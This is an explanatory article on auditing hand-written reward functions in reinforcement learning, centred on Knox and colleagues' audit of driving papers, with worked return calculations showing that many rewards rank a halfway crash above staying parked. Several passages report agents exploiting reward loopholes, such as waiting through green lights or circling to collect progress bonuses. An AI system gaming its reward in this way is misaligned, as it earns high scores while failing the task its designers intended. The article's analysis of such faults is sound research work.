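# Audits of hand-written reward functions in reinforcement learning research

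## What a reward function is and what an audit of one looks for

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In much of the research, a few lines of hand-written code, called the reward function, compute that reward. An audit inspects this code and the settings around it for faults that would lead a competent learner to do something the designer never wanted. The inspection need not involve any learning. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out to judge reward functions independently of the algorithms that would maximise them, and drew up eight sanity checks, most of which need no trained program.

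### A car on a short road

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each *step*, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, then the environment enters a new state and the agent receives one number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of picking each action in each state. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the reward, and it may depend on the state before the action, the action and the state after.

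Take a car on a straight road 100 metres long. Each step lasts one second, and the car covers 10 metres in it. The reward function pays 1 for every 10 metres and takes away 20 for a crash. A *termination condition* ends the run: here a crash, arrival at the far end, or sixty seconds on the clock. The learning algorithm tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole run:

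G = Σ γ^t r_t = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Changing γ changes the returns even when the reward function stays the same. With γ = 1, a clean drive has a return of 10, and a drive that goes well for five steps and crashes on the sixth has a return of 5 − 20 = −15. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 6.5 and −7.7. With γ = 0.5, they are 2.0 and 1.3. The crash penalty is still 20, but discounting over five steps reduces it to 0.6, which is less than the total discounted reward from the earlier steps.

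An auditor therefore needs the whole *problem specification*, which includes the reward function, the discount factor, the termination conditions and the length of a step. Step length matters because discounting is applied at every step. Two of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined used the same discount factor of 0.99, but one had steps of 33 milliseconds and the other had steps of two seconds. A reward ten seconds ahead counts for about 5% of its undiscounted value in the first paper and about 95% in the second.

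The environment and often the policy involve chance, so the algorithm maximises the expected return, which researchers estimate by averaging the return over many runs. Planners and control engineers do much the same but minimise a cost function instead, and most of what follows applies to cost functions too.

### What the designer wants and what the agent earns

The car's designer has a measure of success in mind, called the *task metric*, such as the share of trips that end at the destination without a collision. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) write it as a function M that scores a whole run, and distinguish it from the reward r, which scores a single step. The two can coincide if the reward is 1 on safe arrival and 0 at every other moment. Such a reward is *sparse*, and an agent that begins by acting mostly at random may drive for a very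 long time without receiving it. Designers usually prefer *dense* rewards, which give the agent something at nearly every step. The MetaDrive driving simulator, described in *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, combines both kinds by rewarding movement along the lane towards the destination at each step and adding a one-off reward when the run ends.

When the task metric and the reward differ, bad behaviour can mean either that the algorithm failed to maximise the return or that it succeeded and the return was the wrong thing to maximise. Readers cannot tell which if a paper reports the task metric but not the return. Knox and colleagues make this criticism of most of the driving papers they found to reward behaviour as well as results.

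That complaint rests on a distinction between two kinds of term in a reward function. *Outcome reward* measures things the designer cares about for their own sake, such as arrival, collisions or fuel. *Reward shaping* is extra reward that guides the agent towards those outcomes. For example, MetaDrive has an optional factor for keeping near the middle of the lane. According to a comment in its code, a vehicle trained without this factor can learn to overtake but fail to stay in lane. The factor is a sensible hint to the learner, but passengers don't value being in the middle of the lane for its own sake.

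The difference between terms that measure outcomes and shaping terms, which only give the agent hints, matters because a good optimiser treats every term alike. Knox and colleagues describe a reward function that counts both fuel and collisions. An agent that burns fuel to avoid a collision trades one real outcome for another, and the designer would approve if the weights are right. But if the agent is also rewarded for staying in the middle of the lane, it may stay there when it ought to swerve, and its return may go up while the drive gets worse. Sorting terms into the two kinds takes judgement. For example, a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane measures an outcome where the law requires drivers to keep right, but is shaping elsewhere.

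Some designers try to do without the hints. *CaRL* (2025), a paper on learning to drive in simulation, makes the share of the route completed the only source of reward. Any major infraction, such as a collision, ends the run, and lesser ones, such as speeding, reduce the reward while they last. A crash has no separate penalty, but the car loses whatever reward it would have earned on the rest of the route, so the termination condition serves the same purpose as the penalty of 20 in the example above. An auditor who read only the reward formula would wrongly conclude that collisions go unpenalized.

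Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step without changing the best policies. Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and Φ, the *potential*, is a function that assigns a number to every state. For the car, Φ might be minus the distance left to drive, in tens of metres. With γ = 1, driving ten metres forward then adds 1 to the reward, driving ten metres back subtracts 1, and a loop adds nothing overall. A plain bonus for progress, which rewards approach but doesn't penalise retreat, has no such guarantee. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recalls the standard example, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent on a bicycle learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly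 without reaching its goal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the sum of potential-based terms over a run of T steps as γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), so only the first and last states matter. In its basic form, the guarantee requires Φ to stay fixed during training, and the usual rule for runs that end is that Φ must be zero in every final state, including crashes. No other kind of shaping is safe in every environment, though some may happen to be harmless in a particular one.

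### From formula to code

The agent maximises whatever number the code returns, which may not be the number in the paper. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation that maintains open-source software for reinforcement learning, publishes both for highway-env, a small driving simulator. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page gives the general formula:

R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

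where v is the car's speed, a and b are weights, and "collision" is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. The code for the highway task runs to some two dozen lines and does rather more:

1. It reads the car's speed, heading and lane from the simulator, along with whether it has crashed and whether it is on the road.
2. It rescales forward speed so that 20 metres per second becomes 0 and 30 becomes 1, and clips anything outside that range to the nearer end.
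3. It multiplies speed by 0.4, a crash by −1 and a lane score (1 for the rightmost lane, 0 for the leftmost) by 0.1, and adds the results.
4. It rescales the total so that −1 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1.
5. It multiplies by 1 if the car is on the road and by 0 if it is not.

The general formula omits the lane term. This omission is harmless because the code's description mentions the term, but every operation on the list can introduce a worse discrepancy.

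A weighted sum can go wrong when a weight doesn't suit the units of its term. The reward function of the CARLA driving simulator, as Knox and colleagues record it, adds 1 per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Total damage to the car therefore subtracts only as much reward as 0.02 millimetres of progress adds. The same weight might be sensible on a damage scale that ran into the hundreds of thousands, and the formula doesn't show which scale the code uses. A weight can also have no effect at all. The highway-env settings include a weight for lane changes, set to 0 by default, but the function that computes the terms never produces a lane-change term. A researcher who sets that weight to −1 to discourage weaving will change nothing and see no error message.

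Values read from a simulator may not mean what their names suggest. A comment in the highway-env code directs programmers to use forward speed rather than speed. If the reward used plain speed, which is the same whichever way the car points, a car cutting across the lanes at 30 metres per second would earn the full speed reward. A value can also be missing without causing an error. Farama Foundation's *Ant* page documents a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, with a penalty for hitting things too hard. Users running older versions of the task with a later release of the library that connects it to the physics simulator reported that contact forces were always 0. The program still ran with the penalty in its formula, but the penalty had no effect. Other reward functions take their values from another program. *CaRL* criticises driving rewards that rely on simple rule-based planners,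 because the agent then earns most by copying the planner, including its mistakes.

Clipping keeps rewards within bounds, but it also removes the incentive to improve wherever the value is clipped. On the highway, a car at 5 metres per second and a car at 19 both earn zero speed reward, so an agent driving slowly gets no signal that it should speed up a little. The bounds can also be very tight. The current version of the walking robot's contact penalty clips each of 78 force and torque readings to between −1 and 1, sums their squares, and multiplies by 0.0005. The penalty therefore cannot exceed 0.039 per step, however hard the robot hits the ground, while the bonus for staying upright is 1 per step.

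Rescaling rewards is often less harmless than it looks. After step 4 above, a car that crawls along in the leftmost lane earns 0.67 per step, and a car at full speed in the rightmost lane earns 1. A car therefore gets two thirds of the best possible reward just for not having crashed. The Farama Foundation chose this deliberately, explaining in its documentation that negative rewards may encourage an agent to crash early to avoid further losses. In the same note, it also states that adding a constant to all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, which is inconsistent with that explanation. Multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes the best policy, but adding a constant is guaranteed to preserve it only if the agent cannot affect how long the run lasts. Here it can, because a crash ends the run.

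Conditional steps that are each reasonable when read alone can cause trouble in combination. Step 5 multiplies the reward by zero when the car leaves the road, and 0 is the lowest possible reward as long as step 4 has been applied. But step 4 is optional. If a user switches it off, a crash on the road lowers the reward by about 1, while a crash off the road carries no penalty, because step 5 multiplies the crash penalty by zero too.

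The end of a run needs the same care. The highway-env code distinguishes a crash, which *terminates* the run, from the 40-second limit, which *truncates* it. No reward can follow a crash, but the drive would have continued past the time limit, so an algorithm that treats the time-out as a real ending will learn that no future reward is possible from that point. Knox and colleagues suspect that most time limits in the driving papers exist to make training feasible and aren't part of the task.

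### Restricted languages and kinds of evidence

A *restricted specification language* is a notation for tasks or rewards that can deliberately express less than a general programming language, so that a tool can check properties of anything written in it. For example, one might allow only weighted sums of measurements whose units and ranges the designer has declared. A tool can then calculate the largest and smallest possible rewards from the weights and ranges.

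Ordinary code has no such features to help an auditor. A reward function in Python may depend on earlier steps, draw random numbers, read any variable in the simulator, or call a library that someone else may later change. An auditor has to follow every branch under every combination of settings and know what the simulator supplies in each case. Running the program is of limited help because a test covers only the situations that arise during it. The unpenalized off-road crash requires one changed setting and one unlucky position, and a researcher could train many agents without encountering both.

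Much of the evidence about hand-written rewards comes from people who went looking for faults, and what they found depended on their methods. Close reading of published papers shows what designers chose to reward. Calculating the returns of a few imagined runs shows which of them a reward function ranks higher, at least under stated assumptions about speed and distance. Writing to the authors shows how much of the problem specification was left out of print. It takes experiments to learn whether a reward function that works with one learning algorithm also works with another, so Booth and colleagues trained agents on thousands of reward functions. They also watched 30 experts write reward functions, which is the most direct way to learn how mistakes get in. Bug reports and the version histories of benchmarks record faults in working software, but only those that somebody noticed and wrote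 down. Running trained or scripted policies on a benchmark tests whether a policy can earn a high return while failing the task. Auditors have asked many of the same questions about a newer kind of reward function, the coded graders that score language models' answers during training.

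## An audit of reward functions in 19 autonomous-driving papers

Knox and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin posted their audit of reward functions for autonomous driving in 2021, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Driving suits such an audit because many outcomes matter, including arrival, safety and passenger comfort, and no agreed formula combines them into one number.

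### Choosing and reconstructing the papers

The audit covers 19 papers from 2017 to 2020. Thirteen were all the team could find on reinforcement learning for driving in leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began. The other six come from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. The team picked ten of the 19, arbitrarily by its own account, as *focus papers* and tried to recover each one's full problem specification.

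That usually meant writing to the authors. The appendix marks every detail that came from a reply, and some of these details change how to interpret a formula. In one paper, no training run could end in success, because the simulator kept extending the car's route until something went wrong. Other replies left gaps. The original CARLA paper's first author, for example, only suspected that the discount factor had been 0.99. The patterns in the ten papers were so consistent that the team did not pursue the missing details of the other nine.

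### The eight checks

In the 2021 version, failing any of the first four checks counts as a flaw in the reward function, while failing any of the last four counts as a warning that calls for a closer look.

| Check | What the auditor looks for | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, and the designer gives no good reason to think it harmless | A penalty for every lane change |
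| 2. Wrong preference order | People agree that one run is better, but the worse run has the higher return | A drive that ends in a crash scores above staying parked |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | At the indifference point, where driving and staying parked have equal expected return, the crash rate is higher than people would accept | Driving scores above parking even for a car that crashes once a week |
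| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained agents repeat a bad behaviour that raises their return | A car circles the block to collect progress reward again and again |
| 5. Missing attribute | The formula omits an outcome that people care about | The formula counts progress but not comfort, and the car brakes and accelerates violently |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count the same dented door |
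| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer changed the reward after watching agents train on it | Someone raises the crash penalty until the car stops hitting things |
| 8. Incomplete specification | The paper omits part of the problem specification | Without the step length, readers cannot tell how much a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the reward for arrival |

The journal version moves missing attributes from the warnings to the flaws, leaving five flaws and three warnings. The second, third and eighth checks gave some of the starkest results. Seven of the nine reward functions for which the comparison could be calculated rank a crash above staying parked, and only one focus paper described its specification in full.

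### Rewards for a way of driving

The team judged that 13 of the 19 papers clearly use reward shaping, two arguably do and four do not. Four of the 13 have reward functions that penalise the car for leaving the middle of its lane. Others penalise it for not steering straight, for coming close to other vehicles or for having its turn signal on. Good drivers often avoid these behaviours, but it is easy to think of situations in which they would not.

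The reward function in a 2019 paper by Huegle and colleagues gives the car 1 per step, subtracts the fraction by which its speed misses the desired speed, and subtracts another 0.01 if it changes lane. Knox and colleagues object that such a lane-change penalty discourages a car from moving away from someone who is driving unpredictably. The penalty is small, equal to the penalty for driving 1% too slowly for a single two-second step. But the formula has no term for collisions, so moving away from a dangerous neighbour adds no reward, and at equal speed even 0.01 makes staying in lane the better choice. This probably did no harm in the original task, where collisions appear to be impossible, but it could if another researcher copied the formula into a simulator where cars can crash.

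In a 2019 paper on motorway driving by Min, Kim and Huh, the reward function adds 0.5 for passing another vehicle and subtracts 0.25 for changing lane and 10 for a collision. An overtake with one lane change therefore adds 0.25 whether or not the passengers arrive sooner, and forty of them offset the collision penalty. The function also rewards speed directly, so a car behind a slow vehicle would gain from overtaking even without the bonus.

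In a 2018 paper on a racing game, Jaritz and colleagues rewarded the agent for the car's speed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the car moves away from the middle of the track. Racing drivers use the full width of the track to take corners faster. The agent did not learn to do this because, as its designers wrote, "the car will always try to remain in the track center". They had also tried a version that applies no such penalty while the car is on the road, so the task could be set up without this hint about where to drive.

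Some shaping terms can do much less damage than others. CARLA's reward function subtracts twice the *change* in the share of the car that overlaps the other lane. A car that strays fully into that lane loses 2 and gets the 2 back when it returns. Apart from discounting, the term adds up to zero over any drive that starts and ends in the correct lane, much like potential-based shaping. It therefore hardly distorts the choice between whole drives, but it also hardly discourages a long stretch on the wrong side of the road. The paper still fails the first check because it gives no argument that the term is safe.

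Eight of the ten focus papers use shaping. None of the eight separates the shaping from the reward that measures the task, and none discusses whether the shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. Two acknowledge the shaping, and of those only the racing paper mentions a bad consequence. Three report their agents' return. The other five report only other measures of performance, so readers can't tell what caused any bad driving.

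### Loopholes, omissions and double counting

To test for a loophole, an auditor takes a run in which a trained agent behaved badly, changes it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and compares the returns of the two runs. If the worse run has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, only the racing car that kept to the centre. They suspect that designers who tune their rewards by watching agents would notice a car driving in circles and change the formula before publishing. If so, the published reward functions are weak evidence of how often people write loopholes.

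*CaRL* later reported a less obvious loophole in the reward function of Roach, a driving agent from 2021. The function is similar to the one in a focus paper by Toromanoff and colleagues. Hand-written rules set an ideal speed at each moment, and the reward is higher the closer the car is to that speed. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. According to *CaRL*, agents trained on this reward sometimes learned to wait through green lights too, because CARLA's lights are green only briefly and waiting at the next long red brings a large reward. In many training runs the agents eventually stopped doing this, but the finished agents still slowed down when approaching green lights. In one example the car slows from 4 to 3 metres per second before a green light and speeds up to 5 after passing it.

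The fifth check compares each reward function with a list of eight outcomes that the team thought it should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. All ten focus papers omit at least one. Time, collisions and progress appear most often. The team calls this exercise highly subjective, and some cases are borderline. A penalty for acceleration, for example, partly covers fuel and comfort, but not the fright that passengers feel when a car brakes safely but late. The standard is also very hard to meet. A simulated crossing of one junction takes about four seconds, so it is reasonable to leave out vehicle wear. The omission becomes a fault when someone uses the same reward function to train a car for real roads.

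The team gives no count of redundant attributes, but its appendix contains likely candidates. In a 2019 paper on driving through a roundabout, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka reward speed up to 5 metres per second and also subtract 0.1 per step to encourage a quick arrival, which the speed term already encourages. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards the distance covered along the lane in each step and, in a separate term, the speed. With steps of fixed length, these are almost the same measurement. Such double counting need not cause bad driving, but anyone who lowers one weight to make the car less hasty will get a smaller effect than they expect.

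### Tuning until the car drives well

For eight focus papers, the authors told the team how they had designed their reward functions. In every case, they had written a sum of terms and then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the trained agent drove acceptably.

Knox and colleagues object to this on principle, because the reward function defines the problem and nobody should adjust a problem to suit a candidate solution. They also expect practical problems. A designer who tunes the reward function with one algorithm and short training runs learns only that it works in those conditions, but typically trains the final agent for longer. If the paper then compares several algorithms, the comparison favours the one used for tuning. The team knew of no research on these consequences in 2021, but Booth and colleagues later studied them experimentally.

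They accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may tune a shaping term freely if they keep it separate from the task's own reward, because shaping is part of the solution. Designers may also revise the task's reward when an agent's behaviour helps them better understand what they want, provided the revision only records that new understanding. In practice, these cases are hard to tell apart from ordinary tuning unless the designer keeps notes.

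Researchers still tune reward values by hand. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a reward of 2 for respecting traffic rules, a penalty of 10 for unsafe behaviour and a penalty of 50 for severe violations, and attributes these values to "empirical fine-tuning".

### How much weight the counts can bear

The shaping count depends on judgement, and the team offers no measure of agreement between independent readers. Some of its decisions are open to dispute. For example, it classes a penalty for entering the opposite lane as shaping, but it lists obeying the law as an outcome, and driving on the wrong side of the road is usually illegal. Reclassifying that penalty would remove at most one paper from the count, because one of the two papers that use it also penalises steering angles that don't fit the current command. Four of the 13 papers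 would have to change category before shaping fell below half of the sample, so the conclusion that most of the papers use shaping is safe even if the exact count is wrong.

All eight designers who replied reported using trial and error, but eight is a small sample. If three in ten designers worked in some other way, a random sample of eight would still miss all of them about one time in seventeen. This sample was also not random, because the team chose the papers arbitrarily and heard only from authors who agreed to describe their methods. The team suspects that trial and error is common throughout reinforcement learning, but bases this on informal conversations.

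All the papers come from one field and appeared before 2021, at a time when researchers trained driving agents on far less data than they do now. The papers were published in selective venues, so the flaws are probably not limited to careless or obscure work. But most of the checks examine formulas, and a flawed formula does not prove that a particular trained car drove badly because of it, as CARLA's nearly self-cancelling lane term illustrates.

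### Driving rewards since the audit

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the reward terms from a set of driving papers published up to 2023 into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Nine of the papers leave out comfort. Thirteen add the terms together, which gives the designer no way to specify that safety matters more than progress. None adapts the reward to changes in driving context, such as moving from city streets to a motorway. The review supports the earlier finding on missing attributes, but it is only partly independent evidence because at least seven papers appear in both studies.

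The two studies differ on shaping. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous term for risk, such as time to collision, the time until the car would hit something at its current speed. Knox and colleagues count rewards for keeping a distance from other vehicles as shaping, and would presumably want an argument that a time-to-collision term is safe. The argument for including the term is that, without it, a near miss and a careful drive receive the same reward.

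Abouelazm and colleagues also object that the eight checks are hard to carry out. For example, they consider it impractical to search by hand for unintended incentives in a domain as complex as driving, and they call for automatic validation. The green-light loophole supports their objection, since it was found through trained agents and would have been difficult to predict from the formula. The objection is weaker for the other checks, because reading a formula for shaping terms or missing outcomes takes little time, and the audit's return calculations take a few lines per paper.

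*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) is one attempt at automation. It represents the reward as an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states, and ranks safety first, then progress, then comfort. A model checker, a program that searches every possible behaviour of the automaton, then tests requirements such as "no reward increases once the situation is unsafe". When a requirement fails, the checker returns a counterexample, and the designer can repair the reward before training starts. The check covers only the requirements the designer thought to include and what the model of the vehicle represents.

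Other researchers changed the rewards. *CaRL* cites the audit and sets three principles for its route-completion reward: the total reward available is finite, the reward specifies what to do but not how to do it, and the policy that maximizes the reward also scores best on the benchmark's metric. Because the total is finite and a stationary car completes none of the route, the car has no incentive to wait at green lights.

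The experiments compared this simple reward with Roach's by *driving score*, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. When the learning algorithm processed 256 samples at a time, Roach's reward scored 34 points and the simple one 21. With 1,024 samples at a time, the simple reward rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2, because on many routes the agents got stuck on behaviour such as not driving at all, which still earned a high reward for position and orientation. The final agent, trained on 300 million samples, scored 64, against 22 for the original Roach. Most of that gap can't be attributed to the reward alone, since the final agent also had 30 times as much data and several other improvements. With each reward at its better setting, the difference is 4 points, and the spread between training runs was 7 points for Roach's reward and 3 for the simple one. The simple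 reward's stronger advantage is that it kept working as training grew, unlike Roach's.

The simple reward would not pass the audit either. It shrinks as the car moves away from the centre of its lane and reaches zero at the lane marking. This is the most common kind of shaping in the 2021 sample. Without this factor, the agents drove competently but ignored lanes. In nuPlan, a second simulator based on recorded traffic, the designers had to allow half a metre of leeway because cars parked at the roadside can make the centre a bad place to drive. The formula's explicit collision penalty is only 1 point, against 100 for completing the route, so a car that crashes halfway keeps about 49 points while a parked car earns none. Knox and colleagues had also noticed that when the reward is based on the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway earns as much on average as one that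 completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

*CaRL* also used trial and error. Runs in nuPlan last 15 seconds, and an agent that finished its route early could earn no more reward, so it had no incentive to avoid a crash. Agents drove aggressively as a result, and *CaRL* added a constant bonus for every moment without a major infraction. It also tested a weighted sum that copies nuPlan's own metric. Trained on twice as much data, this version scored about 2.5 points higher in nuPlan, but the same reward made driving worse in CARLA.

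A reward can also be too simple. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents whose reward contains only penalties end up at almost zero speed, since a car that never moves avoids most of them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) makes a more direct comparison between two driving agents with the same architecture and learning algorithm but different rewards. One reward covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, while the other adds terms such as comfort, lane position and speed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra terms, because the collision penalty is 0.5 in the simple reward and 3 in the complex one.

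*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that adjusting the weights in a long sum of reward terms often brings limited gains, because agents may still favour whichever term has the largest values. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) cites the audit as a reason to replace the single sum with separate objectives ranked by priority. Designers then don't need to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth, but they still have to choose and rank the objectives, and they could include a shaping term among them.

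The familiar terms persist in new work, including when a language model writes the reward function. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* penalises distance from the lane centre. For *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote 200 reward functions for a racing game, and one of the ten most common kinds of term rewards staying near the centreline of the track. This category is called "optimal path following", although the same incentive kept Jaritz and colleagues' agent from taking corners well. Three more of the ten reward overtaking, gaining a place and closing the gap to the car ahead, and these overlap heavily.

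Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on papers published since 2021. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) catalogues the reward terms used with CARLA by purpose and by how often they give a reward, as a guide for choosing terms. Such a list shows, for example, that a brake penalty is meant to improve comfort, but not whether it would discourage an emergency stop.

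## Calculating whether a reward function prefers crashing to staying parked

The second check on the list needs only the problem specification and some arithmetic. The auditor picks two runs, A and B, where people agree that A is worse, and calculates whether A's return, G(A), is less than B's return, G(B). A single pair in the wrong order shows that the reward function is flawed. A strong human preference for the lower-scoring run suggests that the flaw is serious, though the pair doesn't measure how serious.

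Knox and colleagues compare two runs between which they expect a strong preference. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays where it was last parked. They presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision. They calculate the returns without discounting because they consider the discount factor an aid to learning, not part of the problem, in tasks with a definite end. Most of the papers trained with a discount factor, though, so the calculation is worth repeating with discounting to see whether the result changes.

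### The CARLA reward on a one-kilometre route

The paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, *CARLA* (2017), trained an agent with this reward at each step:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δ means the change since the previous step, d is the distance covered along the route in metres, v is the speed in kilometres per hour, and c is the accumulated collision damage. The shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane are s and o. Because every term is a change, the undiscounted sum of rewards over a run depends only on the values of these five quantities at the start and the end.

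For a 1 km route, the audit assumes that the car is travelling at 60 km/h when it crashes, that the damage is total, and that the car is entirely in the opposite lane. The crash run then earns:

- 500 for 500 metres of progress
- 3 for going from 0 to 60 km/h
- −0.00002 for total damage, on a scale from 0 to 1
- 0 for the sidewalk, which the car never touches
- −2 for the opposite lane

The run that ends in a crash earns a total of 501 and the parked car earns 0, so the reward function ranks the two runs in the wrong order. A clean drive earns 1,003.

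With γ = 0.99, the calculation also requires a speed and a step length. At a steady 60 km/h and 0.1 seconds per step, the car covers 1.67 metres per step and crashes after 300 steps. The progress reward shrinks from 500 to 1.67 × (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99), or about 158. The 3 points for speed come at the start and keep their value, while the lane penalty at the end shrinks to 0.1. The crash run therefore has a return of about 161, which is still higher than the parked car's 0. Discounting was unlikely to reverse the order, because it shrinks late rewards the most and the crash comes last. It does narrow the gap between the crash run and a clean drive, whose return falls to about 169. Measured from the start of the run, an agent that crashes halfway loses half of the possible return without discounting, but only 5% with it.

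The scale of the damage term is uncertain. *CARLA* gives a range of 0 to 1 for the two overlap terms but none for damage, and describes the simulator's collision reading as "cumulative impact". According to CARLA's *Measurements* page, the reading is an accumulated impulse in kg·m/s. On that scale, a 1.5-tonne car that hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops would register about 25,000, and the agent would lose 0.5 points. The units may have been different in 2017, since the simulator switched to SI units only with CARLA's *release 0.8.0* (2018). If the reading was then in kg·cm/s, the agent would lose 50 points for the same crash. That would fit better with the 2017 paper's suggestion that the agent may have hit pedestrians least often because of the "large negative reward" for doing so.

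The reward function prefers crashing to staying parked on all of these scales. Even with a 50-point penalty, the crash run earns 451 points. The collision reading would have to exceed 25 million to bring the return below zero, about ten times what this crash would register in kg·cm/s. *SECANT* (2021) uses a later CARLA reward that gives the unit as newton-seconds, which are the same as kg·m/s, and sets the weight to 0.0001. That reward would subtract 2.5 points for the same crash, as much as it gives for 2.5 metres of progress.

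### Results for nine reward functions

The audit could make this comparison for nine of its ten focus papers. In the tenth, by Huegle and colleagues, the task appears to make collisions impossible. Four of the nine are new here. *LeTS-Drive* (2019) plans a car's path through crowds of pedestrians. A 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues covers junctions where the car's view may be blocked. Liang and colleagues (2018) trained an agent that first imitates human drivers, and Wang and colleagues (2020) trained one that chooses manoeuvres for a separate planner to carry out.

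| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Clean drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaritz and colleagues | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Liang and colleagues | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Min, Kim and Huh | 667 | 0 | 1,354 |
| Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| *CARLA* | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Wang and colleagues | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
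| *LeTS-Drive* | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The returns given here for Min, Kim and Huh and the crash return for *LeTS-Drive* differ from those printed in the audit, which don't follow from its own formulas and assumptions. The difference is about 1% or less for Min, Kim and Huh and large for *LeTS-Drive*.

Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than staying parked. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the focus group, but from reading the formulas they expect a similar proportion to fail.

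Six of the seven failing functions penalise collisions, but the penalties are too small relative to the rewards the car collects on the way. Toromanoff and colleagues' function subtracts 1 for a collision, and the car gains that much in a tenth of a second at the right speed. Liang and colleagues' function adds the speed in km/h to the reward ten times a second, so at 60 km/h two steps of driving more than offset the collision penalty of 100. The two functions that pass give no positive reward before arrival and subtract a small amount at each step, so a long drive cannot build up enough reward to offset a crash.

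An auditor therefore has to check the size of a formula's collision penalty as well as its presence. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists collision penalties among the most frequently used terms in CARLA rewards, but their frequency doesn't show whether the weights are large enough. In *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, the collision penalty is 200, and the car receives a reward at each step equal to its speed in metres per second. A car driving straight at the desired 8 metres per second gains 7.9 per step after a small constant deduction, so after 26 steps its total reward exceeds the collision penalty.

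### From a certain crash to an acceptable risk

A reward function that ranks a certain crash below parking may still rank very dangerous driving above it. The third check measures this with a gamble. Suppose a drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

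Solving for p gives:

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Under utility theory, an indifference point p exists whenever a reward function ranks success above parking and parking above a crash. The seven functions that failed the first test have no such point because they rank driving above parking even when a crash is certain.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the formula with returns of −10 for the crash, −5 for parking and 10 for success. Then p = 5/20 = 0.25, or one successful drive for every three crashes. To express this as a distance, they count the successful drives per crash, p/(1 − p), and add half a route for the drive that ends in the crash:

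km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

On a 1 km route, that comes to 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83 km per collision. A car that crashes less often than this gets a higher expected return by driving than by staying parked.

For Isele and colleagues' reward function, p is 0.83. The route across the junction is only about 20 metres, so the indifference point is 0.11 km per collision. Using the paper's discount factor of 0.99 raises it only to about 0.14 km.

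### LeTS-Drive and a misprinted return

*LeTS-Drive* subtracts 0.1 from the reward at every 0.1-second step, another 0.1 whenever the car accelerates or decelerates, and 1000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. The best version of the system took an average of 29.6 seconds and 18.2 decelerations to reach its goal. The maps measure 40 metres by 40, so the audit assumes a 40-metre route, which gives an average speed of 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace.

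A successful drive loses 29.6 points for time and 1.82 for decelerations, so its return is −31.42. A parked car loses 1 point per second until the two-minute limit, for a return of −120. The crash run loses 15.71 points, half of what the successful drive loses, plus the collision penalty. At 1.35 metres per second, the penalty is 1000 × (1.826 + 0.5) = 2,326, so the return should be about −2,342.

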